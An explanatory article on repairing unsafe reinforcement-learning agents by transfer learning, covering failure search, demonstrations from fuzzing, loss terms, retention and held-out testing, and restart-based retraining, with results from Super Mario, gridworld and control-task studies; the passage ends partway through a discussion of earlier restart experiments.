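# Repairing unsafe reinforcement-learning agents by transfer learning: what is retained and what is forgotten

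## What does it mean to repair an agent by transfer learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act in an environment by trial and error, using a numerical score as feedback. Developers use it to train game players, simulated drivers, robots and language-model assistants. A trained agent can do well in nearly every situation and still act unsafely in a few recognisable ones. To repair it by transfer learning, developers train its existing neural network further, aiming to remove the unsafe behaviour and leave the rest unchanged.

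A driving agent might handle most junctions but hit cyclists who appear from behind parked vans. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three real collisions of this kind. In one, in February 2024, a driverless Waymo car struck a cyclist whom a delivery truck had hidden from view at a San Francisco intersection. Nothing suggests that reinforcement learning caused that collision. A *scenario* here means a starting situation and the conditions under which the agent then acts, such as a junction with a cyclist behind a van. In a *failing scenario*, the agent breaks a stated safety requirement.

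### States, rewards and the policy

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, which in driving might be the road layout and the position and speed of everyone on it. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya et al., 2025) uses a compact version of this model for simulated cars. Ten times a second, the agent picks one of 91 actions, each combining one of seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering angles. The reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −0.75 each for colliding and leaving the road.

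Training does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less. By the definition that Ribeiro, Melo and Dias (2019), in *Multi-task Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give, the return from time $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

with $r_t$ for the reward that the agent earns at time $t$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a collision three seconds ahead still counts at $0.99^{30}$, about 74% of its penalty. Because of this, training can in principle teach a car to slow down well before the van.

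A *policy* is the learned rule that gives the agent's action in a situation $s$, or the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action $a$. Here the policy is a neural network. As the faulty driver nears the van, its policy might give "keep speed" a probability of 0.9 and "brake" 0.1.

The network rarely receives the whole state. In the simulator of Cornelisse and colleagues, each car's input covers only what is within 50 metres at the current moment. A cyclist behind a van is part of the state even when the car's input doesn't include the cyclist.

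In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) define safety by a set of *unsafe states* that the agent must not enter. Entering one is a safety violation and ends the episode. In their Super Mario Bros. experiments, the unsafe states are those where Mario loses a life. For the driving agent, they are those where the car and cyclist touch. Defining unsafe states differs from adding a penalty to the reward, because enough progress can outweigh a penalty. Their Mario agent received a penalty for every lost life, yet on one level of the game, another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training made it less safe.

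### How training changes the network

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. The driving network of Cornelisse and colleagues is small, with about 50,000. After the agent has acted, the training program computes a gradient: for each weight, how much a tiny increase would raise the (log) probability of the action just taken. It then shifts all the weights $\theta$ at once, in one common scheme by

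$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\bigl(R_t - V(S_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t).$$

Here $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and the action at time $t$, $V(S_t)$ is the program's estimate of the return from that state, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. If braking turned out better than estimated, the bracket is positive and braking becomes more probable, whereas a worse result makes braking less probable. The same weights produce the action at every other junction, so the change is not confined to vans, and training on new material can destroy old behaviour. Researchers call this failure catastrophic forgetting.

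Training methods also differ in where their experience comes from. *On-policy* learning uses only experience generated by the current policy, while *off-policy* learning can also use experience from an earlier version of the agent, another program or a person. Off-policy methods usually keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the training program draws random batches. In the Mario experiments, this buffer holds the latest 20,000 steps, and a second buffer permanently stores demonstrations of correct play.

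This choice matters for a repair because a policy that fails in some state rarely tries the action that would have prevented the failure. On-policy training learns how to act in a state only from the continuations it samples there, as *Where RL Breaks* (2026) points out for language models that solve reasoning problems. The training in that paper scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same problem. When every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the learning signal is exactly zero. A car that never slows for vans has a similar problem. Its first collisions make "keep speed" less probable, but once $V$ has learned to predict the collision, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and the data contain no example of braking to learn from.

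One more quantity recurs in nearly all work on repair. The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere, and in general it changes if they swap places. Suppose a repair lowers the probability of "keep speed" beside the van from 0.9 to 0.1. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the new policy from the old one in that state is about 1.76. If the same repair moves an action's probability at an ordinary junction from 0.90 to 0.88, the divergence there is about 0.002. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy on examples of corrected driving, adjusting its weights to shrink the divergence between the action probabilities behind those examples and the policy's own. A developer can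 also use the divergence to keep a repaired policy close to the original.

### From the old task to the failures

*Transfer learning* means using something learned on a source task to help learn a target task. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) lists many things that can be transferred, including demonstrations and the action probabilities of another policy. Repairs mostly use a simpler form, which *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) also describes, where the agent starts the target task with parameters from the source task instead of a random policy. *Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a network from its current weights on new data or a new task.

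In a repair, the source is the old training distribution, the full mix of scenarios on which the agent first learned, and the target is the failing scenarios. According to Zhu and colleagues, source and target can differ in their states, actions, rewards, physical rules or starting situations. In the van case, the car, the road and the physics stay the same, and the scenarios differ mainly in where the episodes start and who is hidden there. Nearly everything the agent knows is therefore still useful. But the similarity also causes a problem, because a van with a cyclist behind it and a van with nobody behind it can look identical to the car's sensors. A policy that slows for one must then slow for both, so the car will take longer than before to cross some junctions.

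The textbook definition also doesn't require the agent to keep its old skills. Zhu and colleagues define the aim as finding the policy that performs best on the target task, averaged over that task's starting situations alone. By that standard, a driver that masters van junctions and forgets roundabouts counts as a complete success. A repair has to teach the new skill and preserve the old ones, and the second requirement comes from a neighbouring field, lifelong or continual learning.

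Current robot work follows the same pattern, but trains the policy to imitate good examples instead of maximizing a reward. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), the policy resumes training from its previous checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and uses only corrections that passed a check. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) trains on equal shares of the robot's original demonstrations and its corrections to limit forgetting.

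### Why developers repair rather than start again

The obvious reason to repair an agent rather than retrain it from scratch is to save computation. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) noted that restarting a large system could take weeks or months of computation. Its examples include OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2 that trained for ten months while its developers kept changing it. The developers kept the trained network through each change because restarting would have been too expensive. On a set of Atari games, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned an old network with a better optimiser, and in 20 million frames it matched the performance that the same optimiser had reached from scratch in 400 million. Tappler and colleagues compare restarting to rewriting a program from scratch every time a test fails.

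More recent driving work shows similar proportions of repair to original training. Wei and colleagues used one billion simulated steps for their repair, 1% of the hundred billion used to train the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues trained their agents for 24 hours on a single graphics processor and found that the agents did badly when their destination was behind them. On 13 hand-made scenes of this kind, the agents reached 53.5% of their goals. After fifteen minutes of fine-tuning on those scenes, they reached every goal.

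The other reason is that the old policy mostly works. Training again from scratch starts from different random weights and presents situations in a different order, so it produces a different policy with failures nobody has yet catalogued, rather than the same driver with one fault removed.

Not all further training repairs an agent. When Wei and colleagues gave the old driving policy another billion steps of its ordinary training, its average score on a hard set of test tasks went from 58.5 to 58.7 out of 100. When they used the same budget but added a search for corrections to the policy's failures, the score rose to 66.6. Most of those failures were cars that waited too long and ran out of time, so the gain is largely in competence and only partly in safety.

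### What further training cannot mend

Fine-tuning with the old reward pushes the policy towards a higher return, which is the wrong direction if the reward is flawed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used reward functions from published research to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine functions that allowed the calculation scored the crash higher. The reward of Cornelisse and colleagues ranks these two cases correctly, since a crash that ends the journey earns minus 0.75 and standing still earns 0. But their simulated cars carry on after a collision, and a car that incurs one collision penalty and still arrives earns 0.25 before discounting, more than a parked car. That may be tolerable for simulated traffic, but for a car that must not hit cyclists, developers would have to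 correct the reward before repairing the policy.

Missing information also limits repair. For any fixed weights, a network without memory gives the same action probabilities for the same input. If a cyclist was visible a second ago and has now passed behind the van, a policy that receives only the present instant cannot take that into account. Fine-tuning can still repair this case if the van is in the input, because the policy can learn to slow for vans. But the same simulator leaves out cyclists and pedestrians, so fine-tuning inside it could not teach a car about them. Information can also be missing because sensors fail. Nyberg and colleagues cite Apple's 2023 report to the California authorities, which includes 11 cases in which something obstructed a test car's sensors and the safety driver had to take over.

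Some scenarios have no safe way out. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, even with an instant reaction. If the cyclist emerges 8 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, every available action ends in the unsafe set. At 30 km/h the same car stops in a little over 4 metres. Research on motion planning calls these situations inevitable collision states, a term that *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) uses for hidden traffic. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulates a motorcycle behind a truck. The planning program that ignored hidden traffic was 1.6 metres from the motorcycle when it tried to brake, and it crashed, while the program that allowed for hidden traffic had already stopped.

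A repair therefore has to begin early enough for some action to help. Tappler and colleagues test their agents from states where a search has already found a safe continuation. Wei and colleagues go back to a point between half a second and six seconds before a failure and retry from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. They found a usable correction from only 41% of the starting points they searched, though another driving style might have worked from some of the rest.

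### Three demands on a repair

A repair has to fix the known failures, keep what worked, and hold in new situations. Each demand is easy to meet if one ignores the others. A car that never moves will hit no cyclists, and an untouched policy keeps all its old skills. A network can also learn thirteen particular scenes and nothing about the fourteenth. To check all three, developers need separate collections of scenarios:

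- The *repair set* holds the failing scenarios that train the repair, say forty junctions with vans.
- The *retention set* holds scenarios that the old policy handled correctly, for a second test after the repair.
- The *held-out failures* are failing scenarios of the old policy that developers keep out of the repair and use only to test it.

The fifteen-minute result of Cornelisse and colleagues covers only the 13 scenes used for the repair, on which they report full success. They report no second test of ordinary driving and no test on other scenes of the same kind. Avoiding new unsafe behaviour is part of the stated aim of Tappler and colleagues, but on one Mario level their first round of repair removed most of the known failures and caused others elsewhere, leaving the agent less safe overall than before. A second round removed most of the new failures.

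Wei and colleagues measured both retention and failures on test tasks that were not used in the repair. The policy repaired by a search for corrections reached its goal cleanly in 38.9% of the runs where the old policy had caused a collision, and it completed 95.1% of the runs that the old policy had completed. Ordinary further training scored 30.0% and 96.3% on the same measures. The search for corrections therefore did about nine percentage points better on the collision runs, with a spread of three to five points between training runs, and about one point worse on retention.

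## How are failing scenarios found and used to re-train the agent?

To repair an agent, developers need scenarios in which it fails and examples of how to act safely in them. Random testing finds few failures once an agent is well trained. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained four agents on simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, until the agents rarely failed. They then ran each agent from 100,000 random starting conditions. Each failed between 56 and 226 times, so the most reliable one failed about once in 1,800 runs.

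In their Super Mario Bros. experiments, Tappler and colleagues search for dangerous situations, test the agent in them, repair it with further training and run the same tests again. To their knowledge, their 2024 paper was the first to discuss policy repair for deep reinforcement learning.

### A search for dangerous moments

Tappler, Cano and colleagues had developed the search two years earlier, in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A simple program plays the level by *depth-first search with backtracking*, without involving the trained agent. It follows one sequence of actions until Mario loses a life or it reaches a state it has already visited on the same path. It then returns to the latest state that still has an untried action and continues from there, stopping when it completes the level. The successful sequence of states and actions is the *reference trace*,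 which need not be a fast or elegant way to play.

In an example from the 2022 paper, the program starts in state $s_0$ and has two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$. Taking $a$ again leads to a dead end, the group of four states $s_2$ to $s_5$. The program returns to $s_1$, tries $b$ and reaches $s_6$, and from there $a$ leads to $s_7$. In $s_7$, action $a$ leads to another dead end, while $b$ leads to the goal, $s_{10}$. The reference trace is therefore $s_0, s_1, s_6, s_7, s_{10}$. The search has also found two dangerous states on this trace, $s_1$ and $s_7$, where taking $a$ leads to a dead end.

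The paper defines a *bad state* as one from which every policy ends in an unsafe state with probability 1. A *boundary state* is not bad, but at least one action in it can lead to a bad state. For example, a car that needs 12 metres to stop and has no room to swerve is in a boundary state when a stationary obstacle is just over 12 metres ahead. It can stop in time if it brakes now, but if it keeps its speed for one more step, a collision is inevitable.

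Randomness makes the search more expensive, because the same action can have different results. The program has to repeat each action until it has probably seen all of them. If the rarest result has probability $p$, the number of repetitions needed to see it with confidence $c$ is

$$n = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

To be 90% sure of seeing a result that occurs one time in ten, the program has to try every action in every state 22 times. For a result that occurs one time in a hundred, that number rises to 230. The program also has to return to earlier states repeatedly, which is easy in a game but impossible on a road.

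In Mario, the search uses only two actions, running and jumping to the right, so it can wrongly label a state a dead end when Mario could have escaped by running left. This doesn't affect the repair experiments, because the agent there also only moves right. The search took between 8 and 153 seconds on the first four levels.

### Testing the agent at the boundary

To test the agent, a program replays the reference trace up to a boundary state and then lets the agent act. In the 2022 experiments, the agent chose the next 40 actions and failed the test if Mario lost a life during them. Tappler and colleagues ran every test ten times because the outcome could vary.

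After 80,000 episodes of training each, the agent with two moves failed about 10% of the tests, and the agent with the most moves failed about 38%. Starting some tests a few steps before or after a boundary state, still on the reference trace, exposed failures that the tests at the exact boundary had missed. No test started in a bad state. This was deliberate, because an agent cannot avoid failing from there, so the failure is not evidence about the agent's policy.

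A high reward in the game did not guarantee safety. Across agents and stages of training, agents with higher rewards usually failed fewer tests (correlation −0.7), but among agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

For the 2024 repair experiments, Tappler and colleagues made the tests slightly harder by giving each step a 1% chance of replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one. An agent that passes close to danger will therefore sometimes fail, while one that keeps its distance will not. The team also ended each test before the next boundary state, so that each failure is tied to only one boundary state. Level 3 has 31 such tests and Level 4 has 16.

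The failure rate in these tests can differ from the agent's failure rate in ordinary play, because an agent that takes another route through the level may never reach some of the boundary states but could still fail the tests there. An agent can also pass a test by surviving without progressing through the level.

### Other ways to find failures

A depth-first search finds places where the level is dangerous, whichever agent is playing. Tappler and colleagues contrast their search with STARLA, a tool by Zolfagharian and colleagues (2022) that looks for failing runs of the particular agent under test. A learned failure predictor guides STARLA's genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising candidates.

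Training an agent also produces a record of where it failed. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, a tool that uses this record of environment settings and their outcomes to train a classifier that predicts failure. In a parking task, a setting consists of the car's starting position and heading, the target space and the spaces that other cars occupy. Indago changes the parts of a setting that most affect the predicted chance of failure, then runs the agent only on the settings where failure is predicted to be most likely. This saves most of the search time, because running the agent is the slow step.

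Biagiola and Tonella compared Indago with an earlier method that also predicts failures but draws candidate settings at random. In tests on a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, Indago found 50% more failures. The settings in which the agent failed were 78% more diverse on average, and its behaviour in them was 74% more diverse.

Many search methods use low reward as a sign that a failure is near. This works poorly on an agent that almost always succeeds, as Lin and colleagues show with Cart Pole, a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which runs came close to failing. Two reward-guided methods needed more than 2,000 tests on average to find the first failure, while random testing needed 492.

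Lin and colleagues instead ask the developer which starting conditions look hardest. For the pole, these are the largest starting tilt and speed. Their method begins near those conditions and places each new test far from the earlier ones, in case the guess is wrong. It found the first failure on Cart Pole after 63 tests. But on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, it needed 444 tests, while MDPFuzz, a reward-guided method, needed 96, apparently not counting the 2,000 preparatory runs that MDPFuzz requires. A repair also needs many failures, so finding the first one quickly is only a start.

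He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, use the records of one search for failures to begin another. They search for two hours and record everything the agent does. They then train a second agent, the *challenger*, from these records alone and run both agents from the same starting conditions. If the challenger earns more reward from a given start, they count that start as a fault in the original agent. They call the method self-referential because the standard of comparison comes from the agent's own history. Not all of these faults are unsafe, since an agent can also lose reward by being slow.

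### Why failures should be diverse and avoidable

A long list of failures can consist mostly of similar cases. On Mountain Car, He and colleagues found 3,752 faults on average, but these fell into only 58 cells of a grid laid over the starting conditions. Training on all of them would be mostly repetitive, so a varied set of failures is more useful for repair than a large one. Repair also depends on how the failures are distributed. Lin and colleagues found that some agents fail throughout a connected block of starting conditions and others at isolated points. The agent already handles the conditions around an isolated failure, so correcting that failure could easily disturb its behaviour nearby.

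An unavoidable failure is also useless for training, because there is no safe response to imitate. The search methods address this differently. Tappler and colleagues know that failure is avoidable from each of their boundary states, because the reference trace continues safely from it. Biagiola and Tonella restrict their settings with rules that keep the task solvable, such as one that forbids a parked car in the target space. For their three simpler tasks, Lin and colleagues check that other agents can solve every failing start. In the method of He and colleagues, each fault comes with a run that earned a higher reward, though that run was not necessarily safer.

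### Collecting examples of safe play

The reference trace passes each dangerous place in only one way. To get more variety, Tappler and colleagues use *fuzzing*, a software-testing technique that produces many altered versions of an input. They start from the reference trace and evolve a population of 100 action sequences over 50 generations. In each generation, the program inserts, replaces, removes or appends actions, and sometimes joins the beginning of one sequence to the end of another. It favours sequences that earn a high reward and reach states no earlier sequence reached. Every sequence that completes the level becomes a demonstration.

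This takes 5,000 episodes of play per level, or about 50 minutes to two hours. To check the results, a team member also completed each level 50 times by hand. When the team trained new agents, the automatic demonstrations worked about as well as the human ones on most levels, but the human demonstrations led to faster learning on Level 3.

Fuzzing works here because random changes to a Mario run often produce another complete run. For robots, *Agentic-Teacher (2026)* describes a coding agent that writes a corrective program for each kind of failure, tests it from starting states that led to failure, and keeps the successful runs.

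### The repair, step by step

The repair starts with the boundary states where the agent failed its tests, which the paper calls *repair states*, and with the demonstrations from fuzzing. It then runs as follows:

1. The program goes through every step of every demonstration and keeps those whose state lies within a distance $\Delta$ of a repair state. In Mario, distance means the difference in horizontal position, and $\Delta$ is about as far as Mario travels during one test. The selection therefore covers the approach to the danger as well as the escape from it. These steps go into the permanent demonstration buffer.
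2. The unrepaired agent plays the level until its own experience fills the 20,000-step replay buffer.
3. The program updates the network 200,000 times from these two buffers, without any new play. Each update uses 32 steps. At first nearly all of them come from the agent's own experience, and the share of demonstrations then rises evenly until it reaches one half.
4. The agent plays 5,000 further episodes and continues to learn, with half of each batch still drawn from the demonstrations. New experience gradually replaces the old in the replay buffer.
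5. The developers run the tests again. If the agent still fails some, they add the new repair states to the old ones and repeat the procedure.

The gradual increase in step 3 is the main difference from the method that Tappler and colleagues adapted, which at first trains only on demonstrations. That would suddenly and completely change the mix of data for a network that has so far learned from its own play. Instead, the number of demonstration steps in each batch rises by one about every 12,500 updates until it reaches 16.

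The replay buffer gives the network some practice on the old agent's play, a simple form of rehearsal, but the practice doesn't last. If an episode takes 100 steps, new experience replaces the last of the old agent's play after 200 of the 5,000 episodes. The buffer then holds only the changing agent's play across the whole level, so training still covers places away from the repair states, but only those the agent currently reaches.

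The distance measure is also rough. Two moments count as identical if Mario is at the same horizontal position in both, even if he is in mid-air in only one of them or an enemy is in a different place. Some of the selected steps may therefore have little to do with the failure.

### What the network learns from each batch

The Mario agent's network doesn't give probabilities of actions directly. It gives a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$, which estimates the return if the agent takes that action in state $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest number, except for occasional random moves during training. Learning means changing the weights to reduce a *loss*, a measure of how wrong these numbers are. The loss in the repair has four terms:

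$$J = J_{DQ} + \lambda_1 J_n + \lambda_2 J_E + \lambda_3 J_{L2}.$$

The first term, $J_{DQ}$, compares the network's estimate for an action with a one-step target, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. An older copy of the network supplies the next-state estimate so that the target doesn't shift each time the network is updated.

In Mario, a fatal jump may begin many steps before the fall. The second term, $J_n$, therefore adds up the rewards from ten steps before using an estimate for the rest. The effect of a lost life then reaches the earlier decision in one update, rather than passing back one step at a time.

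The third term, $J_E$, applies only to demonstrations. It penalises the network unless the demonstrated action scores higher than every other action by some margin. Suppose that at the edge of a pit the network values running at 8 and jumping at 7, and the demonstrated action is jumping. The demonstration shows how well jumping worked, but it cannot correct the estimate for running because it contains no run into the pit. The third term still pushes the value of jumping above that of running, so the repair can teach an action that the faulty agent hardly ever tries.

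The fourth term, $J_{L2}$, penalises large weights, which discourages the network from fitting accidental details of the data.

The multipliers $\lambda$ weight each term. Tappler and colleagues set all three to 1 when training new agents. For the repair, they lowered $\lambda_2$ to 0.1 so that imitating the demonstrations would change the policy more gently.

### The Super Mario results

The agents in the repair experiments had trained for 15,000 episodes without demonstrations. Each round of repair added 5,000 episodes. For comparison, Tappler and colleagues gave the same agents another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training, which equals the total for two rounds of repair and the fuzzing. They ran each procedure five times. All five runs started from one base agent, so the variation between them shows how much chance affects the repair of that agent, but not whether other faulty agents would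 respond as well. The results cover levels 3 and 4.

Level 3 has many pits, and the base agent had not learned to play it well. Another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training improved neither its score nor its safety. After the first round of repair, the agent passed almost all of the tests, but its reward was still low because it was failing at a point in the level that no test covered.

The developers found this point from the length of the episodes, which kept ending there. For the second round, they added demonstrations from around that point. They also raised $\lambda_2$ back to 1 and increased the number of updates before new play from 200,000 to 500,000, because the policy now needed a larger change. The reward rose above that of agents trained with demonstrations from the start, and the rate of failed tests stayed low. The developers made all three changes at once, so we can't tell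 from this experiment which of them helped.

Level 4 is easier, and the base agent already earned a good reward there. It is also the level where further ordinary training made the agent less safe and the first round of repair replaced old failures with new ones. That round changed the policy considerably, which also made the reward unstable. The second round trained the agent on both the old and new failures. Afterwards, a single test still failed in three of the five runs, and the paper reports no other remaining failures.

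One round of re-training was not enough on either level. On Level 3, the test results looked good, but the agent was still failing between the boundary states, where it was not tested. On Level 4, the tests showed that the first repair had caused new failures. If those failures had also fallen between boundary states, the repair would have looked like a success.

The comparison with ordinary training supports the use of demonstrations, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the repair algorithm, because only the repaired agents saw examples of successful play. A fairer test would give both groups the same demonstrations and vary only the selection near the failures, the gradual mixing or the buffer of old experience.

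### The gridworld results

Tappler and colleagues also repaired an agent in a gridworld, a simple maze of squares. The maze has three rooms with doors, and lava that is unsafe to step into. Ordinary training had not reliably taught agents to finish this maze, so the demonstrations again had to teach the agent to complete the task as well as to stay safe. The base agent tended to walk close to the lava, where a single random action could kill it. The repaired agent kept further away and reached the goal in fewer steps.

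The size of the improvement is uncertain. According to the text, the agent's failure rate over 5,000 tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062 after the repair, a reduction of 96%. But the axis on the chart of these results ends at about 0.03, far too low to show 0.16. The 0.16 may be a misprint for 0.016, in which case the repair removed about 61% of the failures. The text also describes a standard deviation of 0.013 between the runs with additional ordinary training as exceptionally high, which makes more sense if the rate was 0.016. The training time is also inconsistent, at 2,000 episodes in the text and 20,000 in the plots.

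Either way, the repair helped, and the paper reports the difference as statistically significant. Additional ordinary training did not reduce the failures. The other three gridworlds add no evidence on repair because the agents already did well enough in two of them and the third has no lava.

### The same tests before and after

Tappler and colleagues describe no held-out tests. The boundary states that reveal the failures also determine which demonstrations the agent trains on, and the same tests then measure the repair. In the first round, the tests that the base agent had passed serve as a small retention set and reveal the damage on Level 4. But any test that the agent fails in one round shapes the training data for the next.

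The low final failure rates therefore show only that the agent learned to handle those particular places. The uncovered failure on Level 3 is a reason to doubt that this learning carries over to other dangerous places. The random actions in the tests vary the situations a little, but the levels stay the same, so an agent could pass by learning what to do at each position without learning anything general about pits. The developers could have checked for this by leaving some failing boundary states out of the repair and testing the agent on them.

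He and colleagues came closer to such a check. They fine-tuned their agents on the runs in which the challenger had earned more reward. They then tested the repaired agents by repeating the failing starts from their first search and by running a new two-hour search. The table gives the number of failures, averaged over five runs.

| Task | First search, before repair | Same starts, after repair | New search, after repair |
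|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk. The repair removed 98% of its failures on the known failing starts, but the new search still found 105 starts from which it fell, only 58% fewer than the first search. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, failures dropped by 74% on the known starts and by 31% in the new search. Testing only on the known starts would have greatly overestimated the repair of both robots. Cart Pole is the only task where the new search found no failures.

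The search looks for the weak points of whichever agent it is testing, so a random start would cause a failure far less often, and these counts can't be read as failure rates. Some of the failures are also harmless, since in Mountain Car and Acrobot (a jointed pendulum that the agent must swing upwards) the agent fails by taking too long. The fine-tuning data came from a separate search, so the known starts are not strictly the set used for repair. But the challenger had learned from records of the failures from those starts, and the repaired agent learned from the challenger, so the two tests still differ in how closely they match the training.

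## Where can the correction come from if there are no safe demonstrations?

The Mario repair depended on examples of safe play, which a program could produce by altering a successful run. This is harder on a road or in a hospital corridor, where most random changes to a good run would end in a crash. Developers may know exactly where an agent fails but have no recording of anyone handling that situation well. They then need another training signal. The agent can practise the situations where it failed, an optimiser can adjust the agent's weights to reduce the danger that a second network predicts, or a slower controller that plans ahead can supply safe actions.

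### Starting episodes where the agent failed

An agent that rarely fails gets little practice in the situations where it does. Marzari, Donti and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, therefore begin some training episodes in regions where the agent broke a rule such as "avoid collisions". They call these regions *retrain areas*. The starting state $s_0$ of each episode comes from a mixture of two distributions:

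$$s_0 \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho + \varepsilon\,\bar{\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ is uniform over all states and $\bar{\rho}$ is uniform over the retrain areas. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, about three episodes in ten begin near an earlier violation. In the published algorithm, $\varepsilon$ starts at 1 and decreases linearly to a chosen minimum, so episodes begin near earlier violations most often at the start of training.

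The program builds a retrain area by taking the state one step before a violation and putting an interval of fixed width around each number in it. For a robot with a laser scanner, a width of 0.05 might turn one distance reading into the interval from 0.03 to 0.08. If every interval in a new area is close enough to the matching interval in an existing area, the program merges the two. This keeps many similar collisions from crowding out the rarer kinds.

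The agent acts from its new starting point and receives a small penalty for each violation, and the training program applies its usual policy-gradient step. The extra episodes give the agent more chances to compare turning away with driving on, but it still has to discover the turn by itself. Starting one step before the collision may also be too late to avoid it. Wei and colleagues' driving repair starts its retries earlier.

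The theoretical claim concerns how well the program can predict the effect of an update. It has to judge a new policy $\pi'$ from states that the old policy $\pi$ visited, which introduces an error. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard on-policy method, rests on an upper limit for that error. Marzari and colleagues derive the corresponding limit for mixed starts:

$$\bigl|\bar{\psi}(\pi') - \bar{L}_{\pi}(\pi')\bigr| \le \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\bigl[(1-\varepsilon)k + \varepsilon k'\bigr] \le \frac{4\alpha^2\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

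Here $\bar{\psi}(\pi')$ is the new policy's true expected return, $\bar{L}_{\pi}(\pi')$ is the estimate of it, and $\alpha$ measures how much the two policies differ. The constant $k$ is the most that a single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's average, over runs from ordinary starts, and $k'$ is the same quantity over runs from retrain areas. Since the retrain areas are part of the full state space, $k'$ can't exceed $k$, so the limit on the error is at least as tight as it was without the restarts. If an update raises the estimate by more than the possible error, the true return must rise too.

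This guarantee covers the return, not the number of violations. It also applies to the mixture of starts, so the return from ordinary starts could fall while the overall return rises. Marzari and colleagues add that the underlying theory doesn't hold for most practical deep-learning algorithms. The case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

These comprise 1,600 training runs, with 50 for each combination of algorithm and task. The results with TRPO and its cheaper relative PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) vary by task:

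- Hopper and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots, here with a speed limit. The restarts led to fewer violations and a lower return. The reward grows with speed, so an agent that respects the limit has to earn less.
- In a power-grid task, the agent schedules generators without overloading the network. The restarts reduced violations and sped up learning.
- In a navigation task, PPO with restarts had fewer collisions and a higher return. TRPO with restarts ended with the same collision rate as before but a higher return.

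Marzari and colleagues also tried the restarts with *Lagrangian* versions of both algorithms. These versions automatically raise the penalty while violations exceed a set limit and lower it once the agent complies. The table shows the share of training steps on which the agents broke the limit.

| Task | PPO | PPO with restarts | TRPO | TRPO with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
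| HalfCheetah | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Power grid | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Navigation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The restarts almost eliminated violations for HalfCheetah but made them more common in the power grid. By the end of training, both running robots stayed within their limits with or without restarts, and the agents without restarts earned more reward. According to the paper, the power-grid agents with restarts did eventually learn to manage the network, while those without restarts never solved the task efficiently.

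For the navigation task, a verification tool also calculated the share of a retrain area in which each policy would collide. In the most dangerous of three areas, restarts reduced this share from 0.59% to 0.22% for PPO but raised it from 0.8% to 1% for TRPO. Restarts did better in ten of twelve comparisons. But the areas came from training the agents with restarts, so this is closer to a test on the repair set than on held-out failures.

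ε-retrain acts during the original training. A developer could apply the same scheme to a finished policy and a list of its failing scenarios, but these experiments don't test that, and they include no retention set.

An earlier experiment with restarts was less successful. Ferguson and Law (2018), in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, trained a simulated car to reach a target while avoiding walls and another, randomly moving car. The trained car still crashed occasionally after hundreds of millions of steps. They suspected forgetting, because crashes become rarer as the policy improves, so the network gets less practice with them. They stored the starting state of every episode that ended with a negative reward and, with probability $p$, began the next episode from one of these states.

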